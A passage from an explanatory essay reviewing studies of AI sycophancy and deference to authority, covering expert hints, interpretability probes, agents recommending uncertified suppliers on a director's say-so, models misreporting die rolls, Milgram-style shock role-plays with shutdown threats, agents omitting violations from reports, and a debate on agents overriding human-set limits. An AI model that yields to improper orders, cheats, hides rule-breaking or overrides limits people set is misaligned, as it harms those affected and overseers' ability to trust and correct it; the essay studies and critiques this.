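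These figures show that models vary widely, but they can't show how much the expert's status mattered, because Celebi and colleagues did not test the same claim from a layperson. GPT-4 may have yielded to the physician's title, the confident tone or the recommendation itself. Measuring rank deference, the part of a model's yielding that is due to the speaker's status, requires comparing its responses to the same claim from at least two speakers of different status.

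### Two studies that disagree about rank

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that users' claimed expertise had almost no effect on how often AI models deferred to them. Seven small models answered questions from 57 academic subjects, each preceded by a user's wrong opinion. On average, the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time. When the users also described themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts, the level they claimed changed that rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model.

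In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) found that a speaker's stated rank had a large effect on how much a wrong hint reduced three small models' accuracy. They gave the models medical exam questions followed by a hint that someone "thinks the answer is B", where B was wrong. They attributed the hint to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. With the physician's hint, accuracy fell to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B, 29% for Qwen3 8B and 34% for Gemma 2 9B. The first-year student's hint had almost no effect.

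The size of the fall is unclear because the paper describes its baseline inconsistently. It describes scoring the models only on questions they had answered correctly without a hint, which would make the baseline 100%, but it also gives the baseline as roughly 60%. Llama's accuracy could therefore have fallen by 85 points or by about 45.

This doesn't undermine the comparison between speakers, because they all gave the same hints on the same questions. The chief resident's wrong hints changed 291 of Gemma's answers, the third-year student's changed 117 and the first-year student's changed 68.

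Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference between models cannot be the whole explanation. The prompts differed in several ways:

| | Wang and colleagues | Joswin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the prompt conveyed status | Mostly descriptions of skill | Stages of medical training |
| Who held the opinion | The user | Another person |
| Where the opinion came | Before the question | After the question and options |
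| Speaker's field and the question's subject | Often mismatched | Matched |
| Effect of status | At most 4.4 points | Large |

### Which difference matters

Joswin and colleagues argue that recognised positions such as "physician" influence models in a way that descriptions of skill do not. This is plausible, since one expert description in the other study has the user claim "a deep and broad understanding of the field", which anyone could write. But some of that study's expert prompts used titles such as "professor", so the two studies differ only partly in wording.

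They also argue that models may discount what users say about themselves. Wang and colleagues found that models followed an opinion 13.6% more on average when the user held it than when the prompt attributed it to someone else. The two points are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because models could yield more to users in general and still give little weight to a user's claim to be an expert.

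*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether models defer to rank only when the speaker's field matches the question. It tested 11 models on mathematics, law and medicine. In mathematics, the high-status speaker was a "professor" of no stated subject. When the hint was wrong, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy was about 14 points lower if it came from a professor rather than a high-school student. On medical questions, the gap between a physician and a first-year student was about 25 points. A close match between field and question may therefore strengthen deference to rank, but does not seem necessary for it.

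The order of the prompt may also matter, but *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) cannot settle how. In five models, changing the order shifted the rate at which they followed an expert's wrong claim by 2.6 to 9.9 points. According to the main text, the claim came before the question in one version and after it in the other. In the appendix, the question comes first in both versions, and the expert's credentials come either before or after the claim. If the appendix is right, the study did not test the difference in order between the two conflicting studies.

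Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how much each word in the prompt contributed to a model's answer. In four of the five models, the claim itself accounted for more of the expert's influence when the model went along with the expert than when it didn't. This fits the finding that a stated opinion matters more than the speaker's expertise. But every speaker had impressive credentials, so the study can't show how the models would have responded to the same claim from a novice.

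The evidence suggests that a recognised title can make a model yield more, but that a vague description of expertise may do little. It is still unclear which feature of the prompt is responsible, because the studies that found a strong effect also put the hint after the question and attributed it to someone other than the user. *Who Endorsed It?* shares two of its three authors and its hint format with the paper by Joswin and colleagues, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. An experiment that changed one feature at a time could show which one is responsible.

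### When the expert is right

Tests that use only wrong hints can detect the harm from deference but not its benefits. Mammen and colleagues gave three models both correct and wrong hints on medical exam questions. The table shows how many percentage points each type of hint raised or lowered each model's accuracy, compared with no hint.

| Who gave the hint | DeepSeek-R1 8B: correct / wrong hint | Gemma 2 9B: correct / wrong hint | Qwen 2.5 14B: correct / wrong hint |
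|---|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 / −1.9 | −8.3 / +2.4 | +6.2 / +18.1 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 / −3.3 | +1.0 / −0.6 | +16.7 / +15.2 |
| Chief resident | +11.6 / −9.3 | +6.7 / −3.8 | +19.6 / +9.4 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 / −35.6 | +27.3 / −22.5 | +39.3 / −6.3 |

Higher rank made a correct hint more helpful and a wrong hint more harmful. For DeepSeek, the physician's hints would raise overall accuracy if the physician were right more than 48% of the time, since 35.6 / (35.6 + 38.1) = 0.48. A real physician would probably do better than that, so deferring could be a good policy for a model that gets only 54% of the questions right on its own, though a much worse one for a model that rarely makes mistakes.

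Some of the no-hint scores look unreliable. Wrong hints from students seemed to make Qwen 2.5 more accurate, which is hard to explain unless its no-hint score was too low. Llama 3.1 8B scored 31% without hints in this study, but Joswin and colleagues report a baseline of roughly 60% for questions from the same collection. The study's researchers took each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters, without having it write anything, and this may work badly for some models. Comparing speakers with one another avoids most of the problem. When the hint was wrong, replacing the first-year student with the physician lowered accuracy by 34 points for DeepSeek, 25 for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

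The same method weakens the paper's claim that reasoning models are just as susceptible. These models normally work through a problem in writing before they answer, but the test did not allow this.

How much the models defer to people of each rank also doesn't closely match how much those people know. A chief resident knows far more medicine than a first-year student, and probably almost as much as a physician about the questions in a licensing exam. But in both DeepSeek and Gemma, about three quarters of the difference in effect between a student's wrong hints and a physician's came from the step between resident and physician. The Canadian obstetrics residents similarly deferred to a colleague only a year or two ahead of them because she was playing a fully qualified doctor. Correct hints from first-year students even lowered the two models' accuracy, although a hint from a student who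 does better than guessing is some evidence for an answer.

### Doubt and pressure

A model may give in to disagreement because it was unsure of its answer, much as a nurse may defer to a doctor out of doubt as well as fear. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, estimated how unsure seven models were by asking each question 50 or 100 times. They measured how much the answers varied using *entropy*, which is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two. They then suggested a new answer, which was always wrong, and asked the model to choose between that and its original answer.

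| Subject | Average of seven models switching: same answer every time / varied answers | GPT-5.4 switching: same answer every time / varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% / 39.6% | 16.6% / 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% / 35.1% | 9.8% / 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% / 37.6% | 5.5% / 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% / 29.9% | 13.9% / 29.9% |

The models were more likely to switch when their answers had varied, especially in economics. They also switched more often when they had often chosen the new option themselves, as one would expect if they were partly reconsidering the question.

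Guo and colleagues call it "pure sycophancy" when a model switches after giving completely consistent answers. That goes too far, because a model can give the same answer 100 times and still have a poor basis for it. The follow-up message also introduced a new option and told the model to re-evaluate the question, so some models might have switched even if nobody had expressed an opinion. Still, these results are a good reason not to treat every changed answer as an attempt to please.

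The researchers also varied who suggested the new option. A neutral message asked the model to consider it, an assertive one said "I believe" it was correct, and an authoritative one said that an attending physician or a panel of senior economists had just reviewed the question and suggested it. Models generally switched most after the authoritative message. That message added evidence as well as rank, because a panel that has just reviewed a question provides more evidence than one person's unexplained belief.

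In economics, the expert message made GPT-5.4 more likely to switch answers only when it was uncertain. Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B became more likely to switch even when their answers had been completely consistent. GPT-5.4's pattern is closer to sensible use of expert evidence, which should matter most when the answer is in doubt. GPT-5.4 is the newest model in any of these studies of claimed expertise, and developers have since released stronger ones. The large effects in small models may therefore be a poor guide to current systems.

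### Inside the models

Researchers have also examined how a wrong opinion affects a model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates long lists of numbers called *activations*. Normally the model converts only the last layer's activations into a prediction of the next word. The *logit lens* applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's activations to estimate the answer the model would produce if it stopped there.

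In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, two studies found that a wrong answer overtook the correct one at a similar depth. Wang and colleagues found that the user's wrong answer did so around layer 19, and Joswin and colleagues found that the physician's did so at layer 17. The physician's hint made no visible difference in earlier layers, but it may still have affected them, because the logit lens can miss information in a form that the last conversion cannot decode.

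To test whether activations cause an answer, researchers can copy them from one run of the model into another, a method called *activation patching*. Wang and colleagues copied activations from a run where the user gave no opinion into a run where the user gave one, and the model followed the user less. Copying in the other direction made it follow the user more. But in Llama they did this at the last layer, where swapping activations is almost the same as swapping the answers, so we learn little from the Llama result about how the opinion changed the answer.

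They also concluded that models do not represent expertise internally, because the activations for beginners, intermediates and experts overlapped. This is weak evidence, since a small difference between similar activations can matter a great deal. The beginner and expert activations had a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. In the medical study, the average changes that the first-year student and the physician produced in Qwen3's activations had a similarity of 0.85, yet the two speakers affected the model's answers very differently.

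### Does authority erase knowledge?

Joswin and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a physician's wrong hint erases the correct answer from the model's internal representations. They tested this with *probes*, small classifiers trained on a model's activations. They trained the probes to identify the correct option on questions without hints, then applied them to questions with hints. On questions where the physician had changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28, compared with 25% for random guessing.

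The probes may have learned to detect the answer the model was about to give. The model had answered the questions in this test correctly without a hint, so its intended answer and the correct option were the same. Once the hint changed the model's answer to B, a probe that detects the intended answer would output B and be wrong nearly every time. Its accuracy would therefore fall below chance, as it did here, whether or not information about the correct option was still present.

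The researchers argue that the information could not have only moved or changed form, because both simple and more flexible probes failed. But neither kind was trained on activations with hints, so neither could have learned a new form. A better test would train probes on activations with hints and check whether they could still identify the correct option on new questions.

The paper's main example also fits badly with erasure, because the relevant knowledge was still available to Gemma but the model didn't use it to choose its answer. Gemma was asked about the urine of a man with diabetes who had gone without insulin for three days. Given the physician's wrong hint, it still correctly reasoned that his urine would be acidic and low in bicarbonate, but then chose an option in which bicarbonate was raised.

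In another example, the hint seems to have distorted the reasoning itself. Without a hint, Qwen3 correctly linked a baby's caramel-like smell to maple syrup urine disease. With a physician's wrong hint, it attributed the smell to a different disease that fit the suggested treatment. These are selected cases, and the written reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer, but they suggest that authority can affect a model in more than one way, and that "override" describes some cases better than "erasure".

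### Problems with moving activations around

Joswin and colleagues also tried to isolate the authority signal. For each question, they subtracted the activations without a hint from those with the physician's hint, then added the difference to the activations without a hint. This changed 63% to 82% of the answers to the wrong option. But the calculation only restores the activations that the hint had produced:

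no hint + (physician's hint − no hint) = physician's hint

When they instead added the average of the differences over all questions, at most 7% of answers changed. They took this to mean that the authority signal depends on the question and that simple corrections of this kind cannot work. A simpler explanation is that some hints recommended A and others B, C or D, so averaging the differences cancelled much of the push towards any one option.

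Mammen and colleagues used an average correction to reduce the damage from physicians' wrong hints. They subtracted a direction based on the difference between expert and novice writing styles, mostly in the middle layers. Nguyen and colleagues used a related technique, and in one case a model went from following 96% of wrong claims to following 25%. But picking one of the four options at random would also match the wrong claim 25% of the time. Four of the five models ended up between 24% and 26% in their best cases, so the correction may have made them choose at random instead of drawing on what they had learned.

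### Separating fair updating from sycophancy

Some deference to experts is reasonable, because expertise is evidence, as the earlier calculation about following an accurate adviser showed. To identify sycophancy, researchers need to know how far an opinion ought to change a model's answer. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, approached this with Bayes' rule, which specifies how new evidence E should change the probability of a claim X:

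P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × P(not X)]

The researchers asked models for each probability on the right side of the equation, calculated the answer these implied, and compared it with the probability the models gave after seeing the evidence. Suppose a model gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and estimates that the evidence has an 80% chance of appearing if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. After seeing the evidence, the model should give the claim a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 67%. If it gives 75%, it is inconsistent with its own estimates, whether or not the claim is true. The method therefore works for questions without an agreed answer, such as whether an action in a story is moral.

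The researchers then added an opinion in favour of the claim, attributed in one version to a person with a randomly chosen first name and in another to the user. They counted any extra change when the opinion was the user's as sycophancy. They measured changes in log-odds, where a rise of 0.62 takes a probability of 50% to about 65%, and a rise of 0.07 takes it to about 52%.

| Model | Change when a named person agreed with the claim | Extra change when it was the user |
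|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

For GPT-4o mini, about four fifths of the total change came from the prompt saying that someone agreed with the claim, whoever that person was. A test that compared only prompts giving the user's opinion with prompts giving no opinion would have counted the total change as sycophancy. For Llama, nearly all of the change depended on the opinion being the user's.

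Sycophancy can also make a model more consistent by accident. If the evidence should raise a probability to 67% but the model says only 55%, a user's opinion that pushes the estimate to 65% reduces the error. Atwell and colleagues repeatedly found such reductions in models that had reacted too little to the evidence. In models that had reacted too much, the user's opinion usually increased the error. Measuring error alone would therefore make sycophancy look helpful in some cases and harmful in others.

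The test does not measure whether models defer to rank, because neither speaker had any stated expertise. The Bayesian benchmark also in effect gives the speaker's opinion no weight as evidence, which may be fair for a stranger called Emma but not for a physician answering a medical question.

The same rule could account for expertise. Suppose a model assigns option B a 20% chance of being correct and estimates that physicians choose the correct option 85% of the time, with their mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong options. A physician's support for B should raise its probability to 0.2 × 0.85 / (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 81%. If first-year students are right 40% of the time, a student's support should raise it to only 33%. A difference of 48 points between the two speakers would be fair. If the model instead raised the probability to 95% after hearing from the physician, the increase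 would be 14 points too large.

If a more confident model had given B only a 1% chance, the same physician's support should raise this to about 15%, so the model should keep its original answer. The studies of rank described here show that rank changes models' answers, sometimes by a great deal. But none of them asked models how reliable they considered each speaker, so they don't show how much of the change was unjustified.

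### How training can produce agreement

Models' tendency to agree probably comes partly from training on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second model, called a preference model, learns to predict these choices, and companies then train the language model to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to choose answers that match their own views, the language model learns to give such answers, even if nobody intended this.

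Celebi and colleagues report that Sharma and colleagues analyzed about 15,000 comparisons and estimated that matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being chosen by about 6%. Training can amplify this small preference. If two answers are otherwise equally good, a preference model with even a slight leaning toward agreement will always score the agreeable one higher, so the language model may learn to agree nearly every time. Sharma and colleagues also found that further training against the preference model could strengthen this tendency.

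Preference training can't be the only reason models agree with users' wrong answers. The models tested by Wang and colleagues included Pythia and OPT, which had not been trained on human preferences. Every model tested chose the user's wrong answer at least 46.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Models without this training may repeat an answer because it appears in the prompt, or may have learned from ordinary text that people's statements about an answer are often right.

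This account also explains agreement with users better than it explains deference to experts. A person rating answers may like to see their own opinion confirmed, but has no obvious reason to favour an unknown physician's. Models could have learned to give weight to a title such as "doctor" from ordinary writing, in which doctors are usually right about medicine and other people usually accept what they say.

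Later training seems to add to the effect. Nguyen and colleagues compared two versions of Llama before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. When two experts endorsed the same wrong answer, Llama 3.0 8B followed them 61% to 62% of the time before this training and 91% to 96% afterwards. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72% to 81% before and 90% to 91% after. The comparison doesn't show whether the models learned to please people or to follow the prompt more closely, which may include treating an expert's confident statement as something to act on.

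## Tests of AI agents under orders from a manager

When a model gives way to a mistaken user in conversation, a person still has to act on the wrong answer, but an AI agent can carry out tasks itself and may break a rule before anyone can object. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models play a purchasing assistant that answered staff in a simulated company's chat. An employee listed five suppliers of printer toner and asked which to use. The three cheapest were also the fastest but had no environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest overall charged $2,800. The assistant's standing instructions mentioned a state environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000, and the researchers counted a recommendation as compliant if it named a certified supplier.

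Across twelve versions of the instructions, the models' average compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. Four versions described the regulation as not mandatory, so a low average doesn't mean that a model usually broke a binding rule. When the instructions plainly required certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten models complied every time, and the other two complied 96% and 83% of the time. The assistant only recommended a supplier, and an employee could still have ignored the recommendation.

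Some models complied less often with even a plain requirement when enforcement was weak. Adding an unlikely fine of $2,400 lowered compliance from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% in Gemma 4. In seven of the other ten models, compliance changed by seven points or less. The researchers think a stated fine can make a prohibition look like a price. If "unlikely" means a 20% chance, the expected fine is $480, far less than the $2,400 saved by not complying.

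### Permission from a manager

In another part of the study, the standing instructions also contained either a note from the procurement director, who authorised the assistant to use any supplier, or a board policy of putting cost first. These are the average rates of compliance across the twelve models:

| Added to the instructions | No fine | Small fine | Medium fine | Large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
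| Nothing | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| Director's permission | 17% | 25% | 42% | 54% |
| Board policy | 5% | 5% | 14% | 29% |

Permission from the director cut overall compliance from 73% to 34%. But the researchers tested it only with a softer version of the instructions, which described the regulation without plainly requiring certified suppliers. Those instructions could reasonably be read as leaving the decision to the director. The results therefore don't show how the same permission would affect compliance with a rule that the models had recognised as binding.

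The models' choices under the board policy are harder to excuse. The policy allowed staff to disregard a fine only when the expected fine was lower than the extra cost of a certified supplier. The large fine was $7,200 and "likely", for an expected fine of about $5,760 if "likely" means 80%, the figure the researchers use. A certified supplier cost only $2,400 more, so both the law and the board's test favoured choosing one. The models did so only 29% of the time. They seem to have followed the policy's general emphasis on cost and missed its condition.

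In the note, the director also promised to deal with any compliance questions, so the models may have responded to the offer to take responsibility as well as to the director's rank. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* separates these two influences. It tested 20 models on clinical decisions in about ten million runs. Each case had a neutral version and versions that added a single kind of pressure. Harmful decisions were most common with appeals to authority and offers to take responsibility, and least common in the neutral versions. Without a safety reminder, 10.6% of decisions were harmful in invented cases and 46.6% in cases based on real hospital discharges. A short reminder to check or escalate unsafe requests lowered these figures to 7.2% and 24.5%.

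### The same pressure from an ordinary employee

A clean test of rank deference would give an agent the same message from a manager and from an ordinary employee. Okamoto and colleagues tested both kinds of sender, but with different messages. The closest comparison is between the director's permission and a blunt statement by the employee that they knew about the regulation and had decided to ignore it. The researchers give figures for two models, with the softer instructions and a small fine:

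| | No pressure | Director's permission | Employee's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 76% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 84% | 12% | 12% |

In these models, the employee had at least as much influence as the director. Each figure comes from about 25 trials, so the difference between 76% and 67% could easily be due to chance. The messages also differed in more than rank. Only the employee named a supplier, and the director's note was part of the standing instructions, while the employee's remark came at the end of the request. The comparison does show that an agent may give way to someone without senior rank, but it can't show that rank makes no difference.

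A deadline reduced compliance more than either did. When an employee who claimed no authority said that the toner was needed quickly, compliance fell to 9% or less in every model. Okamoto and colleagues call urgency a "universal vulnerability", but neither certified supplier could deliver in time, so the deadline ruled out both compliant answers. A sensible assistant might have declined to recommend a supplier and referred the problem to the legal department. The researchers excluded replies that named no supplier from their percentages, so an agent that sought a review in this way would get no credit.

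Some of the tests had a second round. If the assistant had recommended a certified supplier and the employee only asked it to double-check, it generally kept its recommendation in 80% to 100% of cases. If the employee instead said that a manager wanted the cheapest option, the six models with reported figures kept it in 0% to 14% of cases. The message about the manager also asked for a different answer, so rank may explain only part of the gap. A standing instruction to obey the law whatever users asked for raised the rate after that message to between 92% and 100% in four of the six models, but only to 50% in GLM 4.7 and 25% in DeepSeek V3.2.

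### Instructions to cheat

The purchasing tests had no human assistants for comparison. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people and models the same instructions. In one task, 390 participants wrote instructions for an agent to report the results of ten die rolls on their behalf. Higher reports earned these participants more money, so some asked the agent to cheat. Another 975 participants acted as agents and could earn a bonus for following the instructions.

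According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, human agents complied with 42% of requests to cheat as much as possible in a die-roll task, and GPT-4 complied with 93%. Both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. In a second task, on tax evasion, the figures for cheating requests were 26% and 61%. The gap in the die-roll task remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions written for the other, so differences in how people phrased their requests to humans and machines did not explain it.

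Köbis and colleagues suggest that people feel bad when they cheat for someone else, while machines don't. But GPT-4, like the human participants, complied roughly a third less often when asked to cheat on tax, which harmed other people, than in the die-roll task. GPT-4 may have responded to the harm about as much as people did, though it complied much more often than they did in the die-roll task.

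The people giving instructions had no rank, so these results concern obedience to a user, not deference to a boss. That may be why so many human agents refused, even though refusing could cost them a bonus. Nearly all of Hofling's nurses, by contrast, obeyed a doctor they had never met. The gap between people and machines might be smaller in an experiment with a real employer.

The researchers also passed the die-roll requests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Llama complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating and the others with 98%. Reminders about honesty reduced compliance, and an explicit ban on misreporting, attached to the user's instructions, reduced it most. GPT-4 responded to these reminders more readily than the newer models. All four models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current agents.

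A manager may get dishonest behaviour from an agent without asking for it. In earlier experiments in the same series, 95% of people reported their own die rolls honestly. When people could delegate the reports by setting a dial between accuracy and profit, only about 15% chose complete honesty. An agent given such a vague goal has no improper order to object to, so it would have to recognise that the goal rewards cheating.

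### Electric shocks in a role-play

*Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) adapted Milgram's experiment for eleven openly available models. Each model played the teacher and had twelve buttons that supposedly gave stronger and stronger shocks. A script supplied the words of the learner and the experimenter. If the model refused, the experimenter insisted, up to five times in a run. The researchers ran eight versions of the test 30 times with each model, or 2,640 runs in total.

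The paper's summary is that most models "reached or approached the final shock level", which is misleading as a description of typical behaviour because a model can count as having reached that level on the basis of a single run out of 30. The models pressed the last button in 800 runs, or 30%. In the version closest to Milgram's, they did so in 65 of 330 runs (20%), and three models accounted for 63 of those. Kimi K2.5 never pressed the last button in any version.

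In half of the versions, the experimenter's last attempt at persuasion was a threat to shut the model down. The threat made almost no difference overall. Models pressed the last button in 406 of 1,320 runs with the threat and 394 of 1,320 without it.

Role-play makes all these figures hard to interpret. The model receives only a text about a laboratory, with no evidence that anyone is in the next room. Milgram's experiment is also famous, so a model's responses may reflect published accounts that the learner was never hurt, or may repeat what the original participants did. Many of those participants may also have doubted that the learner was in danger, but they did hear a voice through the wall. Obedience and refusal in a role-play are both weak evidence of what a model would do with real equipment.

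In an interview reported in CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa describes a second test, a Milgram-style experiment run 80 times with versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Kimi. In 79% of the runs, the agent continued to the final shock. But if a model refused because it was an AI system, the researchers told it to imagine being human. Its choices after that could have been predictions of what a person would do, and the best-known evidence about that is Milgram's own result. The models later rated stronger shocks as less moral than weaker ones. This shows that they could judge the morality of the story, but they may not have believed it was real.

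### Rank among AI agents

Companies increasingly have several AI agents work together, often with titles such as "manager" or "expert". Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, tested whether such titles matter by having two copies of the same model discuss which of two pieces of writing was better. One played a member of the general public and spoke first. The other had one of nine titles, which the researchers sorted into three kinds of authority. They then measured how much more often the first agent agreed with the second agent's initial verdict after four turns than at the start. The averages below, in percentage points, come from the researchers' results for each title:

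| Model and set of texts | Formal position: judge, foreman, management | Personal respect: supervisor, leader, mentor | Expertise: specialist, expert, attorney |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FairEval | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| DeepSeek R1, FairEval | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | 11 | 9 | 8 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that expertise and personal respect influence models more than formal position does. In these tests, that is true of GPT-4o but not of DeepSeek R1. On the second set of texts, DeepSeek's agents agreed about 90% of the time from the start, which left little room for agreement to increase. The categories are also debatable, because a supervisor has a formal position, and that title was among the more influential ones with GPT-4o.

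In a second experiment, the researchers kept the conversation the same and changed only the second agent's title. When both GPT-4o agents were members of the public, the second agreed with the first agent's opening verdict on 91% of the FairEval texts. When the second had a title of authority, it agreed on only 54% to 74%. The researchers infer that agents with authority gain influence mainly by holding their position, while ordinary agents are too quick to agree with anyone. If so, rank works differently among these agents than in a hospital, where juniors defer largely out of fear or doubt. But titled GPT-4o agents often rated the two texts equally, and a tie counted as agreement only if the other agent gave one too, so the lower agreement may partly reflect indecision rather than firmness. In DeepSeek R1, which rarely gave ties, the difference was small for one set of texts and absent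 for the other.

Neither text was objectively better, so agreeing with the titled agent was not a mistake. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes a study with clearer stakes, in which researchers cast six models as pairs such as a manager and an employee or a principal and a teacher. Agents in junior roles were easier to persuade and more likely to carry out harmful requests than those in senior roles, although some effects of status were subtle. A model that plays an employee may be imitating how employees usually talk, but the effect could be the same for a company that gives its agents junior job titles.

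### Problems that agents leave out

An agent that gives in to a manager can still tell people what it is doing. In the purchasing tests, 96% of 6,743 non-compliant recommendations mentioned the regulation, the audit or the fine, often before explaining why the cheaper supplier was worth the risk. An attentive reader could notice this and step in. The other 4% recommended an uncertified supplier without mentioning the rule.

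Some of the models that broke the rule least often were also the least open about breaking it. Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 were among the four most compliant models but had the highest rates of silent violations, at 7.4% and 6.6%. Llama 4 was about as compliant and had the lowest rate, at 1.6%. A company that chose an agent only for its compliance might therefore find the agent's rare violations harder to detect.

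An agent's report may also leave out an ordinary difficulty, such as a missing file that blocked part of its work. The agent may just have written a poor summary, rather than hidden the failure out of something like fear. Either way, the person relying on the work is misled, and a manager who doesn't know about the missing file cannot decide whether the job needs redoing.

Sometimes an agent objects but the software around it discards the objection. Pihlakas and Dagohoy required each reply to begin with a fixed word for pressing or refusing. Their program discarded replies in any other format and asked again, and the model might then comply. Between 32% and 62% of the replies from the two GPT-OSS models were in the wrong format, depending on the version of the test. The researchers believe most of these were refusals, but they have not checked. If they are right, those objections had no chance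 of being heeded, so q in the cost-benefit rule was zero for them.

Deleting a model's earlier comments seems to have made it more obedient too. In half of the versions, the program recorded each choice to press or refuse but removed the model's comments, much as some companies trim an agent's history to save computing costs. Models pressed the last button in 36% of those runs, compared with 25% when their comments stayed in the record. DeepSeek V3 accounted for much of the difference, pressing it in 66 of 120 runs without its comments and 8 of 120 with them. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suggest that a model may stop more readily when its earlier doubts are in the record, and may continue the pattern when the record is little more than a list of its own button presses, but they have not tested this directly.

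### Should an AI agent disobey?

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that developers should build agents that sometimes refuse instructions. The model is the guide dog, which stays put if its handler tells it to cross in front of a car. An agent capable of *intelligent disobedience* would have a standing goal, such as the handler's safety, and work out what the person wants and how they plan to get it. It would then check whether the plan conflicts with the goal. If so, it could suggest another plan, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the instruction. For example, a guide robot might notice that a turn that is safe in itself leads towards a dangerous crossing, and propose a different route.

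A rival approach puts human control ahead of finishing the task. An agent built this way must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

The experiments give a reason to want more disobedience from AI agents, because agents that did what they were told recommended unlawful purchases and misreported die rolls. But the same experiments give little reason to trust an agent's judgement about when to disobey. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, treated a legal requirement as binding in every trial until it was told that the fine was small.

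Refusing a task is different from resisting control, and this distinction resolves much of the disagreement. Suppose a manager tells a purchasing agent to order from an uncertified supplier. The agent can say that the regulation forbids it, offer to ask the legal department and decline to place the order. If the manager then switches the agent off or orders the toner personally, the agent does nothing to prevent it, so it has challenged the manager without overriding anyone. Adam Hart, the emergency nurse, did much the same when he refused to give the fluids. A model that keeps refusing to press the shock button under threat of shutdown has likewise disobeyed the experimenter without resisting the shutdown.

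The guide dog fits this description when it refuses to move, but some of Mirsky's other examples do not. In one, a warehouse robot breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. In another, a self-driving car exceeds its speed limit because a passenger is having a medical crisis. These agents would be overriding limits that people had set, based on their own judgment of an emergency.

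When emergencies are rare, this is risky even for an accurate agent. Suppose that one shift in 10,000 involves a fire that would justify breaking the fence. If the robot recognises 99% of such fires and falsely detects one on 0.1% of ordinary shifts, it will break out by mistake about ten times for every justified escape. Allowing it to break out is worthwhile only if a justified escape prevents more than about ten times the harm that a mistaken one causes. That could be true of explosives, but someone should do the calculation before the robot starts work. A robot that alerts a supervisor instead would make the same mistakes but cause much less harm, as long as the supervisor can answer in time.

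Obeying a command to stop can also do harm. If a surgical robot freezes halfway through closing a wound, the patient may bleed. Designers can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance what a safe stop involves, such as holding the wound closed until a surgeon takes over. They cannot remove it, because an agent may meet a situation nobody planned for, and then either the person's command or the agent's judgement has to prevail.

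Putting human control first also does not specify which human should have it. In the purchasing tests, the legal department had added the regulation to the agent's instructions, the director had waived it, and the board had told staff to minimise costs. An agent that obeyed any one of them could claim to be under human control. A useful rule would have to specify who can grant which exceptions, since a director cannot exempt a company from state law.

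## Trials of ways to increase justified disagreement

Encouraging people to object more often is useful only if enough of the extra objections are right. Suppose a hospital's doctors write 1,000 orders, 20 of them wrong, and the nurses challenge 6 of the wrong orders and 10 of the correct ones. After a course on speaking up, they challenge 12 wrong orders and 30 correct ones. The course has added 6 correct challenges and 20 mistaken ones, so it is worthwhile if a correct challenge prevents more than 3.3 times the harm that a mistaken one causes. This condition is easy to meet when a mistaken challenge takes only a minute's conversation. It is much harder to meet when people override a correct order or an accurate AI system, because the override can injure someone.

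In most trials of training, researchers script a superior's error and count who objects. They don't measure how often people object when the superior is right, so a course that taught people to object to everything would look like a success.

Even a mistaken challenge can help. In a clinician's account in KevinMD (2013), a patient's blood pressure fell during an operation, and the clinician asked the surgeon whether the patient might still be bleeding. There was no bleeding, but the surgeons looked again with that question in mind and found a retractor blocking the flow of blood back to the heart. A fair test would therefore score challenges on whether there was good reason for a second look, not only on whether the challenger's guess was right.

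### The two-challenge rule

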